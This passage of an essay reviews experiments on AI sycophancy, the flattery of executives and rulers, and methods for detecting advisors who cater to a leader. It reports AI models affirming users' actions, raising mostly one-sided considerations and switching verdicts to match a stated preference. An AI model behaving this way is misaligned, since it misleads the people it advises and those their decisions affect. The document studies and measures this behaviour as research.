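AI models make it easier to study flattery, because researchers can ask a model and people the same question, or instruct a model to be more or less agreeable. Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Science* that AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated the figure as a relative difference, while The Decoder reported it as percentage points.

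In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues compared human and model answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments. Among answers that clearly took a side, humans approved of what the person had done or planned in 39 percent. The models approved in 77 to 94 percent, and their average of 87 percent was 48 percentage points above the human rate.

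These percentages leave out most of the answers, because Cheng and colleagues counted only those that openly approved or disapproved. With every answer included, their counts give a different picture:

| Answer to a request for advice | Humans | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly approved | 12% | 25% |
| Openly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

The models still approved twice as often as humans, but the larger difference is in criticism, which humans offered six times as often, so the models resemble the avoider at least as much as the validator. Some answers in the last row implied approval, for instance by helping with a plan without questioning it, but human raters often disagreed about which ones did. The human answers may also be a harsh standard, since a popular Reddit comment can be blunter than a friend would be.

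Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. In 51 percent of these cases, the models said the poster was not in the wrong.

### Approval and apologies

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such approval. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. In each case, the forum had blamed the person who posted, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Half the participants read a reply that took their side, and the other half read one that blamed them. In the third experiment, people had an eight-turn conversation with an AI model about a real quarrel from their past. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they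 were to make amends.

| Experiment | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one. People rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to use it again. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

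In the live chats, the approving model raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 percent of its messages, far less often than the critical model did. Participants were about equally likely to describe the two models as objective or unbiased.

These effects come from comparing two kinds of slanted advice. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Nobody talked to a neutral model or went without advice. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the approving model making people less sorry and how much from the critical one making them sorrier. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral group, and add that people often read neutral replies as approval anyway.

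Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this model or a sycophantic one. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that the critical model was responsible for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone is not the same as being unwilling to apologize.

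Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, most of them discussed a personal matter with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, while a control group used none. People who used the sycophantic model felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral model, and no less humble about them. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

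They didn't spend less time with others. The drop in satisfaction seems to have come partly from comparing the AI with people they knew, since it was linked to how close the AI came to making them feel as well understood as those people did. Plutarch's flatterer had to slander a ruler's true friends to keep them away, but an advisor who is always understanding might weaken such friendships without mentioning the friends. The difference in satisfaction was small, though, at 0.19 points over three weeks.

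### Facts and praise in political arguments

An advisor who caters to someone's preferences often combines pleasant facts with pleasant remarks, and most experiments can't show which of them changes people's minds. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total.

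In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans, divided into four groups, had a short conversation with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Three groups discussed gun control: one with a model told to affirm their views, one with a model told to question them, and one with a model given no special instructions. The fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs, as a baseline without political advice.

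*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming model made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points. The questioning model made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme than in the control group. The model without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, which surprised the researchers.

In the third experiment, which had 1,183 participants and used three different models, Rathje and colleagues split the affirming and questioning models into versions that offered facts and versions that didn't. People who received facts ended up more extreme with the affirming model than with the questioning one, but there was no such difference among people who received only agreement or disagreement. The one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable.

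These results suggest that the selector is a more dangerous advisor than the validator, though a leader would rather spend time with the validator. An advisor who did both would be persuasive and likely to be asked back. People are also poor at noticing a slant that favors them. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

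### Thirty decisions with and without AI advice

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions rather than opinions on issues like gun control, and compared people who had AI advice with people who had none. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each completed 10 tasks drawn from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, working out a tax bill, and saying how strongly they would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10 percent inflation. Many of the tasks involved real money. Conlon and Schwardmann took all 30 from an earlier study by other economists, so they couldn't pick tasks that favored a particular result.

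In one task, participants had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double, but had a 10 percent chance of getting lost. Participants first said whether they were leaning toward sending little or nothing, or toward sending a substantial amount. Then, at random, they either decided straight away or first chatted for about three minutes with a standard AI model or a more sycophantic version of it. The sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Everyone did some tasks under each of the three conditions.

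To measure the slant, the researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as the boredom of a paid counting job or its good hourly rate. Another AI model read the conversations and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. Its ratings agreed well with those of human assistants on a sample. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. The chatbot was also more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all 30 tasks.

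People nevertheless moved away from their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this by comparing the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). After a chat with the standard model, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, with each group moving roughly 0.11 toward the other. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant in only 10, even at a lenient threshold. It grew noticeably in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

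| | Standard model | More sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising a consideration if it supported the leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of considerations that supported the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between opposite leanings, compared with no chat | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap much less than the standard model did, and the difference was significant. So slanted advice pushes people toward what they already favored, but in the standard model's conversations, some other influence in the opposite direction was stronger.

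Conlon and Schwardmann think information explains this. Even when 62 percent of the considerations supported the user's leaning, more than a third went against it. The standard chatbot agreed with one participant, who was leaning toward more paid counting jobs, that this could bring in more money, but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect. Someone keen on the money has probably thought less about the boredom, so the warning may influence them more than the encouragement. The researchers also suggest that people may already discount a chatbot's agreeable tone, and that a little validation may make them readier to listen, an idea similar to the advice of Han Fei and Castiglione.

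They also tested some rival explanations. The more sycophantic version moved people less from their leanings, the opposite of what would be expected if they had recoiled from obvious flattery. The chat's content also mattered, which suggests that the chat did more than give people time to think. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect best, and flattering language predicted it least. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment supported the same conclusion.

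Moving away from a first leaning isn't always an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the standard model made modestly smaller errors than those who got no advice, by 0.12 standard deviations. The other tasks had no correct answer, so Conlon and Schwardmann measured how confident people were that they had made the best choice for themselves. Confidence also rose, but this is weaker evidence, because a leader whom the selector has misled feels confident too. The more sycophantic version raised confidence more than the standard one but reduced errors less, though the difference in errors wasn't always significant.

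Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what a sycophantic chatbot would do. Most (82.3 percent) predicted that it would push people further toward their leanings. Among those who correctly predicted that it would draw people away from their leanings, most expected flattery to backfire. Only six experts expected both that the standard model would draw people away from their leanings and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

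### Whether people want more flattery

If people prefer the advisor who flatters them most, they will end up with more flattery over time, however much a standard model flatters them today. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version of the chatbot. They found it very slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a small and only marginally significant difference.

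The researchers also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. The models showed no significant trend in one-sidedness since 2024.

People discussing their personal lives seem to prefer approval more strongly. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

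These results are compatible if people want approval, but only up to a point. The standard model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was already agreeable, so the sycophantic version only added more agreement. The studies of personal conflicts compared approval with neutrality or criticism. What people want may also depend on the question, since someone might want sympathy about a quarrel with a sister but help with the arithmetic on a tax bill.

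How the advisor expresses approval matters too. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that agreeing with the user made an already friendly AI model seem less authentic and lowered trust in it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people rated conversations between chatbots and users. They associated excitement with good qualities in the chatbot and obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, with bad ones, but had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. A selector who reports four pleasant findings in a neutral tone would avoid most of what the people in these studies disliked.

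### Why the results differ

The experiments mostly answer different questions, because they tested different advisors against different alternatives.

| Experiment | AI model | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to approve | AI told to disapprove | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told to agree | Neutral AI | No extra blame after one chat, slightly less satisfaction with other people over three weeks |
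| Rathje and colleagues | Told to affirm | Chat about pets | Attitudes slightly more extreme and certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | No special instructions | Chat about pets | No significant change in extremity |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Standard | No chat | Choices moved away from leanings |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence | No chat | No significant change |

The two experiments that compared advice from an ordinary model with no relevant advice both failed to find that the model pushed people toward their existing views. The clearest harm comes from models instructed to take the user's side. Those instructions don't make the harm artificial, because when Cheng and colleagues gave the conversations from their live chats to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both approved of users' actions about as often as the model instructed to approve. An ordinary chatbot may therefore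 give fairly balanced advice about a stock fund but take the user's side in a quarrel.

The advisor also has less information about a quarrel. A chatbot can explain tax brackets to someone who has misunderstood them, but it knows only what the user has said about the quarrel and can't report how the sister felt. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the AI often gave people examples that fitted their own guesses, so they learned little they hadn't already assumed. People's self-image is also at stake in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their tasks involved strangers and small sums, and they expect that sycophancy could do more damage where a person's identity is involved.

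Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann observed choices, while the other experiments relied mainly on what people said they believed or intended. Someone might leave a chat feeling vindicated and still apologize the next day. This probably isn't the main explanation, though, because Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how confident they were that their first leaning had been right, and the standard model didn't increase their confidence either.

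Unlike the chief executives in field studies of flattery, the participants could not promote or dismiss their advisors. They also weren't making decisions for a country. But the canal calculation shows how an agreeable advisor could help the people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and still mislead a head of government.

Suppose an advisor reports five of the ten findings, three favorable and two unfavorable, which is about as one-sided as the standard chatbot. As before, each new favorable finding doubles the odds of success and each new unfavorable one halves them. One leader is an enthusiast who already knows all four favorable findings and puts the odds of success at 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Only the two unfavorable findings are new to this leader, and they lower the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A second leader knows nothing about the canal and starts at 50 percent. All five findings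 are new to this leader, and they raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

The full file supports an estimate of 20 percent, so the same slanted briefing has brought the first leader closer to the truth and taken the second further from it. Whether advice was balanced and whether it improved the decision are therefore separate questions. The enthusiast is better off with this briefing than with none, but at 80 percent will probably still build a canal that they would have rejected after seeing all ten findings. Conlon and Schwardmann compared slanted advice with no advice, not with advice from someone who reported everything.

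## When the principal rules others

The people in those experiments made small decisions that mostly affected themselves. A head of government decides for millions of other people and may listen to the same few advisors for years, which makes it hard to tell who has influenced whom.

### Who shapes whom

Suppose a leader approves a canal after two years of agreeable briefings from an advisor. This could be *mirroring*, where the leader wanted the canal from the start and the advisor only repeated the leader's opinion. It could also be *steering*, where the advisor wanted the canal all along and agreed with the leader about everything else to win trust on this question. Han Fei's loyal minister does something similar to steering for the ruler's good, while Gorin's man with the planned lie does it for his own.

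It is also possible that neither of them was aiming at anything. We can call this *drift*. Suppose that at each meeting the leader toys with making the canal a kilometer longer or shorter, with equal probability, and the advisor warmly agrees each time, so the plan changes. After 100 meetings, the planned length will typically differ from the original by about 10 kilometers, because the typical distance covered by random steps grows with the square root of their number. If the original length was the one the engineers recommended, and a blunter advisor persuaded the leader to go a tenth of the way back to it after every change, the typical difference would stay at about 2 kilometers.

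Drift can also have a direction that nobody chose. If the leader slightly prefers talking about a long canal, so that 55 of the 100 changes lengthen it, the plan grows by 10 kilometers on average. The leader's values, such as a taste for overruling experts, can drift in the same way. Or the leader may keep the same view but become more certain of it.

| | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
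| Mirroring | Dated records show that the ruler held the view just as firmly before the advice, and the advisor changes sides when the ruler does | The ruler's view changed or hardened after the advice |
| Steering | The advisor had the goal before the ruler did, and risks the ruler's displeasure to protect it | The advisor drops the goal when the ruler loses interest |
| Drift | The final view grew by small steps that both welcomed | An early diary shows that one of them was already committed to it |

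A single case rarely shows whether a flatterer influenced a ruler or only mirrored the ruler's views, because nobody knows what the ruler would have concluded with a blunter advisor. There is a little more evidence if the ruler later replaces the flatterer with a critic. If the policy doesn't change, mirroring is more likely, though the flattery may have already hardened the ruler's view.

With drift, it can be wrong to say that the leader decided freely, as defenders may, or that the advisor was really in control, as critics may. Nobody forced the leader, but a hundred agreeable conversations had shaped the leader's sense of what a reasonable canal looked like. The advisor had little control either, since an advisor who wanted a shorter canal would have had to stop agreeing. They can still share the blame, because the leader could have asked an engineer and the advisor could have mentioned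 that the plan was now 10 kilometers longer than the one they began with.

### What power changes

Fewer people dare to contradict a ruler, and a modest amount of fear has a large effect. Suppose ten officials have noticed that the river is low. If each independently has a 30 percent chance of speaking up, there is a 97 percent chance that the leader hears about it. If fear for their jobs cuts each official's chance to 5 percent, the leader's chance falls to 40 percent. It falls further if the officials copy one another. The leader sees ten informed people raise no objection, and may count their silence as ten separate judgments in favor.

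One-sided advice also harms people who never agreed to it. A leader who asks for it may have no complaint against the advisor, but can't waive the complaints of farmers whose fields flood where the canal leaks. The farmers can object that officials who owed them care put the leader's mood first. They can't object that they were manipulated, since nobody tried to influence them. People who voted for someone else, children, and farmers across the border haven't accepted this risk, even if the leader's supporters accepted it by electing someone who likes flatterers.

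Feedback on a leader's decisions arrives late, and early feedback can mislead. Crowds may cheer at a canal's opening years before the accounts show a loss. By then, the leader has made many other decisions with the same advisors, and may have appointed the people who write the accounts.

### Flattered chief executives

The best field evidence comes from companies, whose chief executives have some of a ruler's power. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied 451 chief executives of American public companies, beginning with a survey in January 2001. They also surveyed 3,135 directors and top managers in a position to flatter these executives, most of whom were not the executives' subordinates. The average respondent reported slightly exaggerating the executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.6 times over the previous year, and expressing more agreement than they felt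 3.3 times. The executives' own counts of compliments and agreement were similar.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by how far executives' ratings of their own strategic judgment and leadership differed from other people's ratings of them. They then used company data to measure how much each firm changed its strategy over the next two years, for example by shifting spending between advertising, research and equipment or by entering new markets.

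Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and the more overconfident ones changed strategy less when their companies were doing worse than competitors. Those companies then tended to keep doing badly. At poorly performing companies, flattery one standard deviation above the average ultimately made the executive 64 percent more likely to be dismissed.

Much of this flattery was insincere, since the survey asked about exaggeration. But the measure could also include people who said only true things and left out the rest. One manager recalled telling a chief executive that he had led his company well through a rough patch, but not mentioning that the whole industry had been recovering at the time. The study can't separate the effect of such remarks from that of exaggeration.

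Park et al. found no correlation between how much executives were flattered and how often colleagues gave them negative information about performance, competitors and the strategy itself. The flattered executives were therefore more like the leader who hears all ten findings from the validator than the one who hears four from the selector. Validation alone did little to change attitudes in Rathje et al.'s experiment, but it may do more when it continues for years and concerns a leader's own ability.

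The flatterers' influence on strategy also looks more like a side effect than a deliberate aim. Most of them were outsiders, and earlier research by two of the same authors had found that flattering a chief executive helps people get recommended for seats on other boards. Someone who wants a board seat has no particular reason to want the executive's company to keep a failing strategy.

Nobody assigned flattery at random, however, so stubborn executives may simply attract people who agree with them. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for earlier flattery and, in further analyses, for earlier overconfidence and narcissism. The results held up, but such adjustments can miss other factors. The link between flattery and overconfidence was also modest, with a simple correlation of 0.24, so flattery alone accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in overconfidence. And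 unlike chief executives, many rulers have no board that can dismiss them after a few bad years.

### Iraq and Ukraine

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British intelligence agencies told their governments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most American agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear program.

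Some of the evidence was false. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball later admitted that he had made up his account of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Most of the people who passed his story to their superiors seem to have believed it, so they were not lying.

Other failures involved what officials chose to report and what they left out. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the CIA had not told policymakers of serious doubts about Curveball. It also found that the president's daily briefings repeated the same few sources so often that they seemed like many, and appeared to be "selling" intelligence to keep him interested. In Britain, Lord Butler's official 2004 review found that the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons had not made clear how limited the intelligence was. The Pentagon's inspector general found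 in 2007 that one of its policy offices had told White House officials that Iraq and al-Qaeda had close ties, without clearly showing that the intelligence agencies disagreed.

It is less certain that anyone was catering. The American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, though it thought their work environment discouraged skepticism. Butler found no deliberate distortion. Many analysts sincerely believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, because it had hidden them before. But the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so it couldn't say much about how the leaders' known wishes affected the advice after it left the agencies. The later British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot estimated that the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009, most of them civilians.

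The evidence about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is weaker, because no independent inquiry has had access to the Russian files. Most of it comes from journalists and from Western and Ukrainian officials, who have their own interests. According to a *Washington Post* investigation published that August, Russia's security service, the FSB, led the Kremlin to expect a quick collapse of the Ukrainian government. Yet a polling firm with close ties to the FSB had found that 84 percent of Ukrainians would regard a further Russian advance as an occupation, and only 2 percent as a liberation. In another poll the firm conducted shortly before the invasion, 48 percent said they were ready to defend the country.

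A briefer eager to please could have left out the first poll and reported, truthfully, that fewer than half of Ukrainians were ready to fight. It is not known whether anyone did this or which figures reached President Vladimir Putin. Officials have also alleged falsehoods, such as inflated reports of how many Ukrainians would collaborate.

Three days before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Putin asked members of his Security Council on television whether Russia should recognize two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated and suggested giving the West one last chance. Putin kept telling him to speak plainly until he said he supported recognition. Nobody on the council opposed it. The meeting was a performance, and the same people may have been franker in private. Seven months earlier, Putin had published an essay arguing that Russians and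 Ukrainians were one people. His advisors may therefore have mirrored a view he already held, hardened it, or both, and we can't tell which from the public record.

### AI advice to leaders and commanders

Several leaders have said they consult AI models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often uses them for a second opinion, and was criticized at home for it (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). Britain's former technology secretary Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice, but his successor, Liz Kendall, had not used chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

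In the South Korean dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies may attend Cabinet meetings, President Lee took the unusual step of publishing the answer he got from Gemini. The answer called the argument against their attendance sophistry that denied the president's constitutional powers. When the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* then asked Gemini whether it was right for them to attend, it answered that this was uncommon and that in principle they were not among those who attend. *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese account of the affair from 凤凰网, reports both exchanges.

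Apart from the word "sophistry", the two answers need not conflict. One is mainly about the president's legal powers and the other about custom. No prosecutor general had attended for 25 years from 2000. A leader who saw only the first answer would have seen only the more agreeable part of the truth. But Lee and the newspaper asked different questions, so the different answers don't prove that Gemini was catering to him. According to 박 (2026), in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*, his office said that he hadn't got the argument from AI and had already made it in Cabinet on October 13, eight days before his post. That suggests Gemini was mirroring his view, though its answer may still have made him more confident in it.

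A private consultation is harder to assess. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Time* account of a December 2025 meeting where President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was ingenious.

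Grok's answer seems to have been accurate, and nothing in the account shows that it affected the decision. But the celebrations confirmed only the answer to the question Trump had asked, not how Venezuela would fare in later years. A leader who trusts an advisor more after one welcome and correct answer may rely on that advisor for harder questions.

Kwik (2025) raises a similar worry about war in *Digital Yes-Men*, arguing that a sycophantic assistant would worsen commanders' existing biases in the short term and lead whole organizations to trust it too much in the long term. He thinks better design can't fully solve the problem, so armed forces must also train users. Asser Institute's *[New publication] “Digital yes-men* gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. That statement would be false, but a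 truthful assistant could do the same damage by answering questions about the target's military value without mentioning the family.

*Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, describes something close to this truthful version, in which a system considers unexpected possibilities but ranks them too low for the commander to act on. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that China's military newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has also warned that sycophantic AI could support commanders' existing choices by ignoring alternatives.

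No study cited here tests these arguments by measuring whether agreeable AI advice changes what heads of government or commanders decide. The closest evidence comes from ordinary users and from chief executives whom other people flattered. One result suggests that leaders could be more exposed to sycophancy than most users, because people in command often sound certain. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, found almost no sycophancy when people asked a question. When they stated the same claim as their own view, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, and the gap grew as they sounded more certain.

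There is also reason to expect less harm, because rulers usually have rival sources of information, such as other ministries, opposition parties and the press. In South Korea, critics could put their own questions to the same advisor and publish the replies, which they could hardly do with a courtier. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson relies on this kind of check in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). Bryson says there is no simple way to monitor whether a president uses AI well, and that the more power people have, the more they need a network around them that holds them to account. This protection is weakest where a ruler has already silenced the press and the opposition.

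An AI model does not fear its commander, as a writer for the military website Wavell Room points out, so it may also raise objections that a courtier would not. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved away from their first leanings after talking to a mildly sycophantic model. According to Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, Prime Minister Kristersson said he sometimes asks AI whether his government should "think the complete opposite", a suggestion few officials would volunteer to him.

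A leader may not act on an objection. When the Trump administration announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* calls this an unprovable example of AI influence. The chatbots also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky. If officials got the formula from a chatbot, they probably saw the warning and used it anyway.

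## How to tell honest advice from catering

A leader can't see an advisor's motives, but can set up situations where a catering advisor and an honest one would probably behave differently. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the advisor's behavior is if they are catering than if they are honest.

### Reversing the leader's preference

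In a *reversal test*, the leader claims to lean the other way and checks whether the advisor's choice of facts changes. Plutarch's trick of pretending to change one's mind is an early version. The test would expose the selector, who would give an enthusiast and a doubter briefings on the canal with no findings in common. The full reporter would give both the same ten findings. An honest advisor with room for only four would still choose mostly the same ones for both, because the low summer water matters whatever the leader hopes.

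The test also works on the other two advisors if the leader compares more than the facts. The validator would praise the leader's judgment for wanting the canal, and then for wanting to drop it. The avoider would not mention that the canal will fail until the leader wanted to drop it.

Advice can change with the leader's preference and still be honest. An advisor might tell an enthusiast about the river and a skeptic about the cheap loan, because each has overlooked that fact. These facts count against the leader's preference, whereas an advisor who is catering chooses facts that support it.

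Briefings also change by chance. Suppose a caterer's facts shift toward the leader's preference 80 percent of the time, and an honest advisor's facts appear to do so by accident 10 percent of the time. A leader who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance of catering should raise that to 89 percent after seeing such a shift, or lower it to 18 percent after seeing none. If accidental shifts happen 40 percent of the time, seeing one should raise the estimate only to 67 percent.

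An advisor secretly working for the mine owners would pass this test by reporting the same four favorable findings to everyone. Passing is therefore evidence against catering but not against a fixed bias.

The test is easy to run on an AI model, because a new conversation normally has no memory of the last one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tried a version of it on 17 models. They asked each model 30 times whether something, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad, and kept the question if at least 80 percent of the answers agreed. In new conversations, the user then stated the opposite preference without giving any argument. The models switched to the user's side from 5 percent of the time (Gemini 3 Flash) to 56 percent (Mistral-7B). They switched more on education (39 percent) than on the environment (7 percent).

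Jiang and colleagues also trained software to detect these switches from a single answer. Given one switched answer and one that had not changed, their best detector picked out the switched one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They had told the models not to mention the user's preference, so ordinary catering may be easier to spot. Still, a leader will usually learn more from comparing two briefings than from studying one closely.

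Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned the comparison into a score:

score = log₁₀ (probability of an answer when the user suggests it ÷ probability of the same answer when the user suggests the opposite)

A score of 0 means the suggestion makes no difference, and a score of 1 means it makes the answer ten times as likely. On personal quarrels, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or about 3.3 times as likely, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times.

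These experiments measured the models' verdicts rather than which facts they included, so a model could score well and still leave the river out of a briefing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that small changes in wording or format can also alter a model's answers. A leader's staff should therefore run each version of the request several times and see how much the briefings vary when the stated preference stays the same.

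They should also test the product that the leader uses. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, described 1,000 conflicts from each side and counted how often a model told both parties that they weren't at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3 percent of conflicts through its developer interface and 43.0 percent through its consumer website. ChatGPT did it 24.2 percentage points more often on its consumer website than through its developer interface.

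The test is much harder to run on a courtier, who remembers the earlier conversation, may suspect a trick, and may stand by the first briefing to look consistent. A leader could instead state opposite preferences to two advisors, but any difference in their advice might then come from the advisors themselves. Switching which advisor hears which preference over several decisions would help separate the two explanations, provided the advisors don't tell each other what they heard. The test also requires the leader to lie to the staff, and a leader who does this often has little right to complain if they stop being frank.

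### Hiding the preferred answer

Han Fei and Bacon wanted rulers to conceal their preferences. Someone using an AI model can do this simply by asking a question instead of stating a view. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared the two approaches in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. The statements varied in certainty, in whether "I" or "the user" held the view, and in whether the view was positive or negative.

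The researchers put the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times each. Two AI models graded every answer from 0 to 3 on each of five features, including flattery and avoiding disagreement. The 24-point gap between questions and statements comes from this study, and it widened as people sounded more certain. Prompts that stated a view as "I" also produced more sycophancy than prompts that attributed it to "the user."

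Dubois and colleagues then compared ways to reduce sycophancy when someone had already stated a view. The estimates below are on a statistical scale where lower numbers mean less of it.

| What was done with the statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| The model was told to answer without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The same model first rewrote the statement as a question | 0.16 |
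| A separate model first rewrote it as a question | −0.55 |

Rewriting a view as a question worked better than telling the model not to flatter. But part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the grading, since a neutral question gives the model no stated view to agree with. Most scores were low, with a median of 1 out of 15. The prompts were artificial, the conversations lasted one turn, and the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting produces better advice.

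A leader who hides a preference keeps advisors from catering to it, but doesn't learn which of them would have. To find out, the leader has to disclose the preference afterward and see whose advice changes. Hiding a preference also doesn't correct an advisor's fixed bias, and it's easy to reveal the preference by accident. An advisor who is asked "How soon can the canal open?" can tell that the leader wants it open.

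A leader who hides too much from an advisor gets worse advice. If the leader favors a canal because it would make transport cheaper for the mines, the advisor needs to know that goal, because a railway might also achieve it. The leader can explain the goal without revealing a preference for the canal.

### Asking for the strongest case against

Machiavelli told princes to ask about everything, but a leader can learn much from asking just one question, "What is the strongest case against this?" It works particularly well on advisors who never lie. The avoider, who answers every question truthfully, would have to say that tolls won't cover the canal's upkeep. The selector could still present a weak objection as the strongest, so it's safer to ask for every finding that counts against the canal.

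Some leaders appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue the other side. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this practice in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much to pay an injured person, and all of them favored a low amount. Each then saw scripted messages, supposedly from the others, in which one member sometimes argued for a high payment. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had assigned it.

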